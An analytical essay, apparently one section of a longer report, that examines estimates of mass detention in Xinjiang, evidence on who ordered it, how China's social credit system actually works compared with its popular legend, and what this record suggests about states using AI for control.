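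Anthropic claims that technology in Xinjiang enabled repression on a scale that humans alone could not achieve, which is doubtful if scale means the number of people repressed. In 1944 Soviet troops deported nearly half a million Chechens and Ingush in about a week without computers, which they could do because they took nearly everyone. China's wider surveillance also still depends heavily on people. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) describes a "distributed" system in which universities, state companies, neighbourhood committees and many informants share the work, and the party coordinates them.

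Software is particularly useful to a government that wants to detain some people and keep the rest at work. Human Rights Watch compares the restrictions on movement in Xinjiang with those under Mao, when police could stop anyone for leaving the area where they were registered. The new controls vary from person to person, so most workers can still move around. A man Human Rights Watch calls Alim spent several weeks in a police detention centre and was then released as innocent. For a week he could go anywhere. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and police took him to the station, where they advised him to stay away from public places and explained that the list changed every day. Without the platform, somebody would have had to follow him to confine him in this way.

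The platform also let senior officials watch junior ones. The app recorded an officer's location with each report, scored officials on their tasks and showed the results to their superiors. This partly supports Amodei's worry that technology will make a government less dependent on willing enforcers, but the official's account shows that Xinjiang was far from that point. By mid-2019, the official said, everyone wanted to leave and nobody was doing the work properly. The Urumqi database shows a similar problem. Police were trying to weed out "filler", the worthless tips that officers and residents sent in to raise their numbers.

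## How many people were detained, and who ordered it

About a million is a reasonable estimate of how many people the party-state held in Xinjiang between 2017 and 2019, but it rests largely on one leaked table. The evidence about who gave the orders is better. Xi Jinping demanded a merciless crackdown in 2014, and according to one leaked account, he asked for more prison space when the region ran short in 2017. It is less clear how far local officials went beyond what he intended.

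### The leaked table

The estimate of one million detainees became widely known in August 2018, when the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination said it had "many credible reports" of a million Uyghurs in camps. The committee did not name its sources. Jessica Batke, in *Where did the one million figure for detentions in Xinjiang's camps come from?* (2019), found two studies that had reached the figure separately. One was by Adrian Zenz, a German researcher who later joined the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in Washington. The other was by Chinese Human Rights Defenders, an advocacy group.

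Zenz began with a table of detainee numbers that sources in the Chinese police had leaked to Istiqlal, a Uyghur exile broadcaster in Turkey. It lists about 892,000 detainees in 68 counties in spring 2018 but omits several large population centres. To fill the gaps, Zenz estimated a detention rate from 27 counties where nearly everyone is Uyghur, Kazakh or Kyrgyz. The table lists 693,273 detainees in those counties, which he put at 12.3 per cent of adults.

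Writers often quote the 892,000 and the 12.3 per cent together, which implies a base of about 7.3 million adults. But the two figures cover different sets of counties, and the published numbers for the 27 counties don't fit each other either:

- 892,000 ÷ 12.3% = 7.3 million adults (this mixes the 68 counties with the 27)
- 693,273 ÷ 12.3% = 5.6 million adults (the base that the 27 counties would need)
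- 693,273 ÷ 4.45 million = 15.6% (the rate, if Batke's figure for adults in the 27 counties is right)

Either the rate or the number of adults must be wrong. The mistake matters less because Zenz then rounded the rate down to 10 per cent for areas where Uyghurs and Kazakhs are more than half the population. He halved it to 5 per cent for the other areas, assuming that officials detained a smaller share of minorities where most residents were Han. He multiplied these rates by the number of Uyghur and Kazakh adults aged 20 to 79 and got 1.06 million. *New Evidence for China's Political Re-Education Campaign in Xinjiang* (Zenz 2018) gives a range from several hundred thousand to "just over one million".

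Even the total of 1.06 million is hard to reproduce. The 2018 article equates it with up to 11.5 per cent of the region's adult Uyghurs and Kazakhs, which implies an adult population of about 9.2 million. Detention rates of 10 and 5 per cent would give at most 920,000 detainees. "About a million" is fair, but 1.06 million is more precise than the method allows.

The estimate assumes that the table is genuine, that the missing places resemble the ones it covers, and that the guess about Han-majority areas is roughly right. The first assumption matters most because the table's own count makes up 84 per cent of the 1.06 million. Without Zenz's additions, the total is still nearly 900,000 people, but if the table is a forgery, the calculation is not evidence of how many were detained.

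Chinese Human Rights Defenders used interviews instead of leaked data. It asked eight Uyghurs, each from a different village in southern Xinjiang, what share of their neighbours the authorities had taken. The answers ranged from 8 to 20 per cent and averaged 12.8 per cent. The group rounded this down to 10 per cent and applied it to the whole region, which gave 1.1 million. Eight people are far too few to support a regional estimate. The group's 10 per cent is also a share of all villagers, including children, while Zenz's is a share of adults only, so the two totals nearly match partly by luck.

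### Other ways of counting

The best check on the leaked table comes from files that somebody hacked from police computers in two counties, Konasheher near Kashgar and Tekes in the north. The hacker gave Zenz tens of thousands of files dating up to the end of 2018. In *The Xinjiang Police Files*, Zenz (2022) used spreadsheets covering about 286,000 people, almost everyone in Konasheher, and found that 12.3 to 12.7 per cent of ethnic minority adults there were in a camp, detention centre or prison. ICIJ, which examined the files with other news organisations, puts the number at about 23,000.

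Village records suggest similar or higher detention rates. Zenz obtained some 25,000 local government files for *Wash Brains, Cleanse Hearts* (2019). In these files, officials had noted who was missing from each household.

| Place | Date | Adults held | Share | Who is in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Konasheher County | 2018 | about 23,000 | 12.3 to 12.7% | Minority adults in nearly the whole county |
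| Six villages in Yarkand County | 2018 | 511 of 3,249 | 15.7% | Uyghur households on village lists |
| Karasu village, Akto County | 2018 | about 99 of 586 | 16.9% | Village households |
| Ayköl, Aksu City | August 2017 | 126 of 592 | 21.3% | Poor households that had lost welfare payments |

The Ayköl figure can't be generalized to other places, because it comes from a list of families who lost their payments, and having a relative in a camp was one of the reasons for losing them. The other samples are better, but they all come from southern Xinjiang, mostly from the countryside. Zenz nevertheless used rates like these in 2019 to raise his estimate to between 900,000 and 1.8 million people held in extrajudicial detention at any point since spring 2017. The upper figure assumes that officials held 10 per cent of Turkic adults even where Turkic people were a small minority, although Zenz concedes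 that he has no data on detention rates in cities. He calls the figure speculative, and it is less well supported than his original estimate of one million.

The regional budget gives a rough minimum for the number of people detained. In 2018 the region gave its minority prefectures 1.59 billion yuan to feed camp inmates. That would feed about 395,000 people for a year at 11 yuan a day, which Zenz gives as the food allowance of an ordinary Chinese soldier, or just under a million at 4.5 yuan a day. Outsiders don't know what the camps spent on food per inmate, but unless inmates ate better than soldiers, the camps alone must have held several hundred thousand people.

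BuzzFeed News' *China Can Lock Up A Million Muslims In Xinjiang At Once* (2021) measured the floor area of 347 compounds that the authorities had built or substantially extended since 2016. It then calculated how many people they could hold under China's own construction standards, which allow five to seven square metres per person in a cell. The total was 1,014,883, not counting more than 100 older prisons and detention centres. The estimate doesn't rely on the leaked table, but it measures capacity in April 2021, not the number of inmates, and some of the buildings didn't exist when the camps were fullest.

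Estimates based on the size of buildings depend heavily on how tightly the guards packed people in. Architects told the BBC that the compound at Dabancheng could hold 11,000 inmates in single rooms or 130,000 in dormitories. The crowded end of such a range is more likely in Xinjiang. Former inmates of a camp in Mongolküre told BuzzFeed News of ten people in cells that should hold four at most by Chinese standards. Police accounts of detention centres are similar. Besides the officer from Jiangxi, Grose quotes one in Keriya County who reported as many as 4,000 inmates in a centre built for about 1,000. Such posts can't show how many people the whole region held, and officers may have been more likely to write about the worst places. But they suggest that a count based on official standards would be too low for 2017 and 2018.

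The Xinjiang Victims Database gives the firmest and smallest count. By December 2025 it listed some 60,000 people detained since 2017, about 6 per cent of a million. This is a minimum, since the database includes only people whose names somebody managed to get out. It is also not a fully independent check on Zenz. As of February 2022, the village files Zenz had obtained were the source of 7,972 of the database's 17,237 entries for people interned under Chen Quanguo.

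### Zenz and his critics

Chinese state media have attacked both original studies. In CGTN's *Misinformation in Xinjiang* (2020), an interviewee complained that one group had spoken to only eight people and that Zenz relied on speculation and biased Uyghur organisations. China Daily repeated a charge by The Grayzone, an American website, that Zenz had got his figure from a single report by Istiqlal. China Daily also objected that Western media had attributed the figure of one million to the UN, when it came from a committee of experts.

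Much of this is true. The group interviewed eight people, the table reached Zenz through Istiqlal, and a spokesperson for the UN human rights office confirmed that the UN had not made the allegation. But the researchers had already admitted the main weaknesses. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *More than 1 million Muslims are detained in China* (2019) quotes Zenz's warning that his estimate depended on "the supposed validity of the stated sources". The critics also wrote before the Police Files came out. If an exile group had invented the table, it would have had to guess a detention rate that matched police spreadsheets no outsider had yet seen.

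Other critics focus on Zenz's politics. *The Idea of the 'Uyghur Genocide' and the Realities of Xinjiang*, an article in Janata Weekly, questions how he came to be considered an expert. He works for an anti-communist foundation, and his 2019 paper ranks Xi with Hitler and Stalin. His politics may colour his conclusions, but they don't make the data in a spreadsheet false.

A more serious problem is that much of the evidence has passed through one person. Zenz wrote the best-known estimate, obtained the village files, received the hacked Police Files and authenticated the leaked speeches. He acknowledges that somebody could plant forgeries to discredit research on Xinjiang. A consortium of news organisations did its own checks on the Police Files, including matching photographs to satellite images, and two other scholars reviewed the speeches. The work on floor space, the police officers'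 posts and the eight interviews didn't depend on him.

Grose concluded in 2026 that the figure of one million is "plausible but remains unverifiable". That seems right for that specific figure, partly because some estimates count the people held at one moment and others count everyone ever held. It is much harder to doubt that the total reached several hundred thousand.

### What Xi asked for

The Xinjiang Papers are speeches and directives from the central and regional leadership. The New York Times reported on them in November 2019. Two years later the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, published transcripts of 11 documents but withheld the originals to protect the source. The regional government called the newspaper's report a fabrication without specifying which parts were false, according to Malaysiakini. The Foreign Ministry did not deny that the documents were real.

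In *The "Xinjiang Papers"* (2022), David Tobin quotes the main orders. In April 2014 Xi told officials to show "absolutely no mercy" and to seize "those who should be seized". He spoke of a painful period of treatment, as if for a disease. In 2017 Chen Quanguo and the regional government ordered officials to "round up all those who should be rounded up". That phrase sets no limit because it doesn't specify who should be rounded up.

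The papers also contain a script for officials to use with students who came home to find their relatives gone. According to The China Project's *Rare leaked documents detail China's abuse of Muslims in Xinjiang*, officials were to say that the relatives had committed no crime but could not leave, because they had caught an "infectious virus" in their thinking. They were also to warn the students that their own behaviour could affect a relative's points. Whoever wrote the script knew that many of the detainees were not criminals.

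None of this shows that Xi ordered the camps. Zenz wrote in 2019 that there was no longer any doubt that Xi had condoned or even commanded the policies. In a 2022 article for ChinaFile, he was more careful and noted that the Xinjiang Papers contain no statement by Xi directly about mass internment in camps. Three years passed between Xi's speeches and the first mass detentions, and "seize those who should be seized" could have meant ordinary arrests.

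The Police Files fill part of this gap. They include a speech that Zhao Kezhi, the national minister of public security, gave in Urumqi on 15 June 2018. By Zhao's account, Guo Shengkun, a senior party leader, visited Xinjiang in April 2017 and reported that the prisons lacked capacity. Xi then ordered the region to hire more staff, enlarge the facilities and spend more on them by a set deadline. Zhao refers four times to "excess detentions", meaning more people than the buildings could hold, and promises money for new detention centres in the south.

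Zenz says the speech is hard to authenticate fully, but a summary on a local government website and a speech by Chen three days later both repeat key phrases from it. Officials in China also routinely credit Xi for policies, and both Zhao and Chen had reason to claim his backing. Chen, for example, told his audience that Xi had sent him to Xinjiang to make it stable. But it would have been reckless for a police minister to invent a specific order from Xi, with a date and a named go-between, in front of other senior officials.

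Zenz also treats the speech as evidence that the authorities held between one and two million people, which is less convincing. Zhao said that separatist or pan-Islamic ideas had influenced two million people, and that religious extremism had influenced over two million in the south. He did not say the authorities had detained them all. The numbers show how many people the leadership distrusted, and therefore how many more it might have wanted to detain.

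### Quotas, excess and reluctance

The campaign looks less orderly at the local level, where governments had been trying out re-education before Chen arrived. Konasheher had re-education sites at county, township and village level in 2014, and by 2015 a centre in Hotan could take up to 3,000 people. In 2016 one village in Maralbeshi County sent 110 of its 1,750 residents for "transformation". Zenz, quoted in Newsweek, described the whole process as "centrally steered yet locally conducted policy experimentation". The camps seem to have begun as a local response to a vague central demand, and the region then adopted them on a huge scale.

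Quotas pushed the numbers up. At least four local officials told Radio Free Asia that they had detention targets, which were 10 per cent of the population in one village and 40 per cent in another. The Police Files refer repeatedly to "500,000 untrustworthy persons", a round number that looks more like a target than a count. One of them was a 32-year-old woman detained in July 2017 for "unusual nightly activities" and for often turning off her phone. In April 2018 a township notice said that officials must detain every untrustworthy person.

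The detentions may have gone further than top officials had planned. The Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation's *Innovating Repression*, a summary of a later paper by Zenz, says that intense pressure led local authorities to detain "far more Uyghurs than planned", and compares this to the excesses of China's zero-Covid policy. This fits an estimate by the news agency AFP that in 2017 the local justice bureaus, which ran camps, spent 577 per cent more than they had budgeted. But BuzzFeed News took the even spread of new buildings, with a camp and a detention centre in most counties, as a sign of careful planning. Both could be true if officials improvised in 2017 while the government built permanent sites to a plan.

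Some officials held back from detaining people. In March 2018, the party announced that it had expelled Wang Yongzhi, the party chief of Yarkand, and Gu Wensheng of Aksu. The New York Times reported that Wang had secretly released more than 7,000 detainees. According to Tobin, the party made officials study the case and put the material online that December. Grose found a report that the authorities in Kizilsu had detained, imprisoned or re-educated over 600 farmers and herders who were party members. Officials in 2018 therefore had reason to fear punishment if they detained too few people, and they had new buildings to hold the extra people if they detained too many.

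The detention patterns are also evidence of motive. In two places in Yarkand that officials linked to the attack of July 2014, 59 per cent of households had somebody in a camp, detention centre or prison. In a village in nearby Makit County with no recorded history of this kind, the share was 20 per cent. The difference suggests that fear of violence mattered (hypothesis B), although it can't explain why one household in five was affected in the Makit village. The detainees' ages fit forced assimilation better (hypothesis C). In the six Yarkand villages, the authorities held slightly more people aged 50 to 55 than aged 20 to 25, whereas a police force looking for future attackers would probably have concentrated on the young. Zenz thinks the aim was to remove the men with authority in each family. Men made up 90 per cent of the detainees in these villages, and a quarter of household heads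 were gone.

The part of the campaign that the leadership designed is evidence of what it would probably pursue with better tools. County officials went beyond that design, which is evidence of how people behave when their superiors punish leniency far more than excess. Officials under that pressure could turn a modest order into a disaster under many different leaders.

An AI system that followed instructions exactly would have no career to protect, so it might not pick up drunks and brawlers to fill a quota. But it also would not have let 7,000 people go, as Wang did. Whatever the leadership had first planned, it accepted what the local officials did. By June 2018 it knew that the region was holding more people than it had room for, and it paid for more room. More obedient tools might have reduced the number of detainees if the leadership had wanted far fewer, but Zhao's speech is evidence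 that it did not.

### Crimes against humanity and genocide

OHCHR's 2022 report concluded that large-scale arbitrary detention took place at least from 2017 to 2019 and affected a significant proportion of Uyghurs and other Muslims, but it did not settle on a number of detainees. It found the allegations of torture and ill-treatment credible, and said the detentions and other restrictions "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". ISHR, a Geneva group that works on UN human rights bodies, calls the report the most authoritative UN assessment of the subject in *breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report*.

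Crimes against humanity are acts such as imprisonment, torture and persecution, when they form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The evidence on the camps fits this definition closely, and the dispute over whether they held 600,000 people or 1.5 million hardly affects that. Amnesty International notes in *Accountability needed for crimes against humanity in Xinjiang* (2022) that it had already reached the same conclusion as the UN, in firmer terms. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote that the abuses "may" be crimes against humanity because it is not a court, and no international court has tried the case.

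Under the 1948 convention, genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The acts that qualify include not only killing but also preventing births and forcibly transferring children to another group. The Trump and Biden administrations both called the campaign genocide, as Newsweek notes, and so do Tobin and Zenz. The Uyghur Tribunal also found genocide in December 2021, based on measures to prevent births, but OHCHR did not use the word.

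Those who apply the term genocide to Xinjiang rely heavily on the birth figures. In Kashgar and Hotan, the two main Uyghur prefectures, natural population growth fell by 85 per cent between 2013, when it peaked, and 2018, while the birth rate in Urumqi rose slightly. Locking up so many husbands would have caused some of that fall, though, and the party-state could have wanted fewer Uyghur children without wanting the Uyghurs to disappear. International courts have also usually taken "destroy" in the definition of genocide to mean physical or biological destruction, which generally excludes making people give up their language and religion, or what many writers call cultural genocide. When Xi talked about treating a disease, he meant changing people who would go on living, and lawyers who have no doubts about the camps still disagree about whether that is genocide.

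## What the social credit system is, and how the single score became a legend

China's social credit system is a loose set of records, blacklists and local schemes, most of them meant to make companies and people obey laws, contracts and court judgments. It does not give each citizen a score for loyalty or good behaviour, and it is separate from the IJOP and other police systems. But a few towns have scored their residents, with real penalties, and officials have used blacklists against critics.

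### Four kinds of record

The social credit system began as a response to fraud and unpaid debts. The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* traces it to the years around 2000, when counterfeit goods flooded the market and chains of firms failed to pay one another. Officials first planned a "national" credit system, but changed the word to "social" in 2002 to signal that society would build it rather than the government. The word did not refer to how people treat their neighbours. The State Council General Office's *Some Opinions Concerning the Construction of a Social Credit System* (2007) still presented the system as a way to improve the market economy. A plan issued in 2014 extended it to a much wider range of social problems. By 2021, 47 institutions were involved, according to *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report by MERICS, a Berlin think tank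 that studies China.

The oldest part of the system is ordinary financial credit reporting. The central bank keeps records of loans and repayments that lenders consult. Its standard reports contain no score, although its credit centre also offers financial scores, as the legal scholar Jamie Horsley explains in *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real* (2018). In December 2025 the bank announced a one-time removal of small overdue debts from these records, and by the following April it had helped more than a million borrowers in Beijing, according to GMT8 Press's *over one million entities have successfully eliminated their bad credit records* (2026).

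A second part consists of regulatory records on firms. Every company has an identification number, under which agencies file its licences, fines and irregularities. Some regulators also grade companies, mainly to decide how often to inspect them. The MERICS analyst Vincent Brussee points out in *China's social credit score* (2022) that Alibaba, the e-commerce group, had the highest possible score in its home province of Zhejiang despite its monopolistic behaviour. Such grading is still growing, and Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) reports a State Council plan for unified rules.

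Courts and agencies also publish blacklists of serious offenders, and other agencies then add their own penalties. Jeremy Daum, an American lawyer who runs a website that translates Chinese laws, gives the example in *Untrustworthy* (Verfassungsblog, 2019) of a company that may have trouble getting permission to trade securities because the food regulator has blacklisted it for selling tainted food.

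Finally, some local governments give residents points. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a research summary from a Stanford University centre, found such schemes in only 19 of about 330 cities.

### The court's list of defaulters

The courts run the blacklist that affects the most people. It names "judgment defaulters", people and firms that have lost a case and not done what the court ordered, usually to pay a debt.

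Debtors who can't pay are supposed to be treated differently from those who won't. Those with too few assets go on a "restricted consumption" list. They may not travel first class, stay in expensive hotels, or buy property or luxury cars, according to Chambers' *International Fraud and Asset Tracing 2025*, a guide for lawyers. The defaulter list is for people who dodge payment. The guide's 2026 edition gives the grounds as hiding assets, obstructing the court, bringing frivolous lawsuits or breaking the spending restrictions.

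Since 2013 the Supreme People's Court has published defaulters' names and partly obscured identity numbers online. Airlines and railways refuse to sell them plane and high-speed train tickets, as Cao (2026) describes in *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings*. But the restrictions don't always work. Gu, a debtor from Jiangsu province, still bought tickets and made 25 trips abroad. His own bank account was frozen, so he linked his parents-in-law's bank cards to the payment app WeChat. A court eventually convicted him of defying its judgment. He was one of 4,461 people convicted of that offence in 2025.

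Debtors usually get off the list by paying or reaching a settlement. The courts have also become more lenient. The Supreme People's Court's annual report to the legislature, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026), states that judges should not list people who truly have nothing to pay with, and should give a grace period to those who are willing to pay and may be able to later. Debtors who can never pay have few other ways out, because China has no nationwide personal bankruptcy law. Shenzhen, a city of more than 17 million people, had settled only 350 personal bankruptcy cases by the end of 2024.

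The penalties can be far out of proportion to the debt. MERICS found a company on the list over a debt of about 600 yuan, less than 100 dollars, alongside firms that had defaulted on billions. People have also been penalized by mistake. Horsley describes a man who was refused a credit card because nobody had told the bank he was off the list, and a student who wrongly lost a university place because his father had not repaid a loan.

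VOA (2023), citing the Financial Times, put the list at 8.54 million people in December 2023, about 1 per cent of working-age adults, up from 5.7 million in early 2020. The number fell in 2024 for the first time in a decade, according to China Daily's *China sees first decline in noncompliance with court rulings in a decade* (2025), and the court reports a further fall of 5.2 per cent in 2025. That suggests the list had about eight million people at most by the end of 2025.

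Another calculation gives a lower figure. According to the state television report *最高法:保持对失信行为高压态势* (奚, 2026), courts added 2.34 million entries in 2025 and removed 2.67 million. That net drop of about 330,000 would be 5.2 per cent of a list of 6.3 million. The two results need not agree, because one person can have several entries. With the published figures, the estimate can't be narrowed much beyond six to eight million.

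Larger figures are often cumulative. Xinhua's *Chinese courts blacklist over 14.5 mln defaulters* (2019) counts everyone the courts had ever listed. Most of those people must have been removed, because the list held only 5.7 million a few months later.

The court's recent figures do not separate companies from individuals, but MERICS reports that agencies had blacklisted 1.1 per cent of companies in 2019. China then had a little under 40 million companies, so roughly 400,000 were blacklisted, compared with several million people. Brussee's *China's social credit system is actually quite boring* (2021), a study of the 28 cities that Beijing had chosen as models, nevertheless identifies companies as the main target. Companies can be the main target even though more people are blacklisted, because most of the rules concern business but most of the names listed are those of people who owe money.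 Authorities also list a company's legal representative along with the company, so that its boss can't start another one.

### How the legend grew

The 2014 plan contains no score for citizens. Daum wrote in 2019 that no other high-level document on social credit mentioned one either. That is slightly too strong, because Brussee found that in late 2016 the State Council said it would "explore" a system of personal integrity scores. But the 2014 plan left "credit" undefined, set 2020 as its end date, and came with a slogan that anyone untrustworthy in one place should face restrictions everywhere. Foreign readers could easily take this to mean that a single national record would start to follow every citizen in 2020.

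The idea of a computed score came mostly from a private company. In 2015 Alibaba's financial arm launched Sesame Credit, which turned users' shopping habits into a three-digit number. One executive suggested that people who bought beer might be less trustworthy than people who bought nappies, and 5 per cent of a user's score depended on the scores of their friends. Users had to opt in, and a good score brought rewards and easier credit. That year the central bank let Sesame Credit and seven other companies prepare to apply for credit-reporting licences, which made Sesame Credit easy to mistake for a government pilot. In 2017 the bank refused it a licence, partly because Alibaba would have been assessing borrowers, lending to them and selling them goods all at once.

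Translation added to the confusion. Horsley notes that English writers often translate the Chinese term for credit reporting as "credit scoring", so an announcement about loan records could read like one about ranking people.

The penalties came from local experiments. The city of Suining reportedly deducted points for petitioning the government and for online comments. In Rongcheng, a small city on the east coast, volunteers reported neighbours who quarrelled or failed to clear snow from their porches. Suzhou planned to penalise people for cheating at online games but never did. Foreign accounts often treated such schemes as national policy. The legend combined Sesame Credit's algorithm, Rongcheng's penalties, the courts' travel bans and the national reach of the 2014 plan, which were all real but never part of a single system.

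Politicians then repeated it. In October 2018 Mike Pence, the US vice president, described "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life". Brussee collects similar statements from European parliamentary debates and online commentary, including a claim that anyone whose score fell to 950 would be "subject to re-education". That claim seems to confuse the camps in Xinjiang with a local scheme that started residents at 1,000 points. Journalists compared the system to an episode of the TV series *Black Mirror*, and some analysts and academic journals also took up the dystopian version, as Szwajnoch (2025) recounts in the doctoral thesis *Beyond Trust and Authoritarian Surveillance*.

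### A town that did keep score

Sceptics sometimes describe the local schemes as little more than loyalty programmes, and MERICS compares them to those run by airlines. This seems fair in the larger cities. About 15 per cent of people in Hangzhou had activated an account, 5 per cent in Xiamen and 1.5 per cent in Wuhu, and account holders had only small rewards to lose.

It was not true everywhere. Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas (2024), whose study the SCCEI summary describes, examined a north-eastern city of one million people that they call "Meritown". They analysed its 2019 rulebook and 45 other local documents, and one or both of them did fieldwork there between 2019 and 2022, including more than 100 interviews. Officials considered the city a national model, and its scheme covered a wider range of behaviour than any other in China, so it shows how far local scoring went rather than what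 was typical.

Every adult in Meritown had a score tied to their national identity number. It started at 1,000 points and rose or fell under 389 rules, of which 124 rewarded people and 265 punished them. The total placed each person in one of eight classes, from AAA to D. People at the top got benefits such as a discount on heating bills, while the police monitored those at the bottom. Banks and the traffic police supplied some of the data, and staff of village and residential committees reported the rest, including how people disposed of rubbish.

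About two-thirds of the offences were already illegal. The other 90 or so let the city punish people for things no law forbade. There were also 71 "severe" offences, which lowered a person's class at once, and a quarter of these were political. Two-thirds of the political offences involved petitioning, which is the legal way to complain to the authorities. Local officials dislike petitions because they draw their superiors' attention to local problems, so these rules probably served the officials who wrote them more than the leadership in Beijing.

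The rules changed with each campaign. When the city wanted more volunteers, it added rewards for volunteering. During the pandemic, it deducted 10 points for not wearing a mask and awarded up to 100 for helping with disease control. The scheme also treated very different acts as equivalent, so a person could offset the 50 points lost for abusing a relative with the 50 earned for 300 hours of volunteer work.

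Meritown watched its own employees most closely. They could lose points for playing cards at work or being rude to the public, and they had to earn points every year to remain eligible for promotion. They also had more ways to gain points than ordinary residents. Farmers did worst. Of the penalties, 28 per cent applied to rural residents and 12 per cent to people in town, but only 6 per cent of the rewards applied to rural residents, compared with 48 per cent for people in town.

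None of this required AI. The most intrusive scheme that researchers have documented ran on a rulebook and on reports from neighbourhood staff.

### Blacklists against critics

The official purpose of the blacklists is to enforce the law, but Chinese law includes censorship, and local officials have considerable freedom to decide what counts as untrustworthy. Early in the pandemic, officials in Anqing, one of the 28 model cities, blacklisted a resident for "causing panic" after the resident posted a video of an ambulance taking away a suspected Covid-19 patient. In 2020, when schools in Inner Mongolia switched to teaching in Mandarin, officials threatened to blacklist parents who kept their children at home in protest. Ningbo's environmental bureau could blacklist a company for failing to correct its conduct after criticism in the media, or for any violation that the bureau "believes" deserves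 it.

Nobody has counted the political cases, but they are probably a small share of listings, because judgment defaulters account for 70 to 90 per cent of them in the model cities. Even a few cases can frighten many people. In a Chinese newspaper survey that MERICS cites, 84 per cent of respondents feared they might be blacklisted without knowing it.

### Limits from the centre

Chinese lawyers and official media criticised the local schemes, often arguing that eating on the underground has nothing to do with credit. In July 2019 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, ordered that personal scores could bring rewards but not penalties. Not all cities obeyed at once, as Meritown's mask rule shows. At the end of 2020 the central government restricted blacklisting to serious violations of the law and threatened to abolish the pilots of cities that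 did not comply. Rongcheng made its scheme voluntary in 2021, and German journalists who visited in 2024 found that people no longer cared about collecting points.

The current policy is in *中共中央办公厅国务院办公厅关于健全社会信用体系的意见* (2025), guidelines that the central offices of the party and the government issued in March. Under them, local authorities may evaluate individuals only as a reference for giving rewards, and may not use private information or anything unrelated to credit. Any measure that takes away rights must be based on national or local legislation. The NDRC's *关于《全国公共信用信息基础目录（2025 年版）》的说明* (2025) explains its catalogue of what agencies may record, which has 13 categories. Agencies may not add information from outside these categories to credit records unless a law or central policy allows it.

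The same guidelines also expand the system by creating new blacklists for the property market, the internet, recruitment and long-term energy contracts. They make data-sharing between agencies the default, with one national platform as the hub. People on the most serious blacklists can face limits on getting civil service jobs.

Removing records has also become easier. In November 2025 the NDRC issued national rules on "credit repair", the process that lets a company get a negative record deleted from the public databases. The rules took effect on 1 April 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *Regulatory Update of the Credit Repair Mechanism* (2025). When the NDRC issued a trial version in 2023, it promised that no penalty would be permanent (China Justice Observer, 2023).

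China has no social credit law, which would give all this a firmer legal basis. The NDRC published a draft in November 2022, and The China Story describes it as a collection of passages from different ministries that never defines social credit. The 2025 guidelines call for passing the law, but Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) does not mention it among the bills it names from the August 2026 meeting of the legislature's standing committee.

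### Unwilling or unable

The reason no national score appeared matters for forecasts about AI. If the leadership wanted one but the bureaucracy could not build it, better technology might make it possible, but it would change less if the leadership did not want one.

There is good evidence that the bureaucracy could not have kept a running score on 1.4 billion people. Leaders wanted agencies to share their blacklists, such as those of polluters, but for several of the specialised lists only 10 to 25 per cent of the records reached the central database. Some cities uploaded their data as spreadsheets or even as pictures. Larry Catá Backer, an American law professer who published a commentary on the 2025 guidelines, thinks that rivalry between officials over data, algorithms and punishments ended the early ambition to build a comprehensive system. When researchers asked local officials in 2019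 what the social credit system was, one replied, "I really can't figure it out", and asked whether the researchers could explain it. The defaulter list works much better, largely because a single institution runs it for a clear purpose.

But a cruder national score would not have needed shared data. Beijing could have told every county to copy Meritown's rulebook and rely on neighbourhood staff, much as Xinjiang's leaders relied on village committees. Instead it banned the penalties. Some cities were already imposing them, so inability doesn't explain the ban. In 2025 Beijing again ordered agencies to share more data, but the same document kept strict limits on how they could use personal evaluations.

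I think China's leadership never settled on a national score. It let towns experiment with scoring, disliked the results, and could not have built an elaborate national version anyway. AI might help combine the data, but it would not by itself overcome the leadership's reluctance.

The reasons for that reluctance are less clear. Public criticism seems to have contributed, which gives some support to the idea that the party-state responds to pressure. But this is a weak test of that idea, because there is little sign that the leaders were attached to local scoring in the first place. Brussee suggests a more practical reason: most people behave well enough for the government's purposes, and it already has covert tools for suppressing the dissidents it worries about. If so, the party lost very little control by giving up the score.

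The record is therefore modest evidence against hypothesis A, that the party wants control as an end in itself. A party that wanted to supervise everyone would have been more likely to spread Meritown's scheme than to restrict it. But such a party might also have dropped a clumsy public scheme while its police built better ones. The restrictions would also be easy to reverse, because they rest mostly on party and government documents, which the leadership can replace without passing a law.

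## Whether the rest of China is policed like Xinjiang

Police all over China buy the same kinds of cameras, phone scanners and databases as police in Xinjiang. They differ mainly in whom they watch. In Xinjiang the party-state treated entire peoples as suspects, while elsewhere it closely watches roughly one person in a hundred and pays much less attention to everyone else. During the pandemic, though, the authorities needed only a few weeks to start controlling nearly everyone's movements.

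### Tibet and the other border regions

Chen Quanguo, the party secretary who oversaw the camps, had already tried out many of Xinjiang's police methods in Tibet. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chen Quanguo* (2017), by Adrian Zenz and the Australian scholar James Leibold, describes how Chen began building small street-corner posts called "convenience police stations" there in 2011. Within a year Lhasa, the Tibetan capital, had 161 of them, no more than 500 metres apart. Beijing moved Chen to Xinjiang in August 2016, and he built a similar network there in about a year.

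| | Tibet under Chen, 2011 to 2016 | Xinjiang, August 2016 to July 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Street-corner police posts | over 700 | about 7,500 |
| Posts per million people | 216 | 323 |
| Security jobs advertised | 12,313 | 90,866 |
| Police jobs advertised per 100,000 people | 400 | 394 |

Zenz and Leibold give the rates for posts per 100,000 people, but their totals are consistent only with rates per million. The job figures count advertised positions rather than officers hired, and twelve recruitment drives for assistant police in Xinjiang in 2017 filled on average only 63 per cent of the places.

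Relative to population, Chen advertised about as many police jobs in Tibet as in that first year in Xinjiang. Yet nobody has documented camps in Tibet that held close to one adult in ten. The comparison is unusually informative because the same official used similar methods on two peoples whose loyalty the party doubted. The most obvious difference is that Uyghur attackers had killed many strangers in Kunming and Urumqi, whereas about 150 Tibetans had set themselves on fire in protest, only eight of them in the region Chen governed. This fits hypothesis B, that control rises with the threat leaders perceive, at least as an explanation of mass detention.

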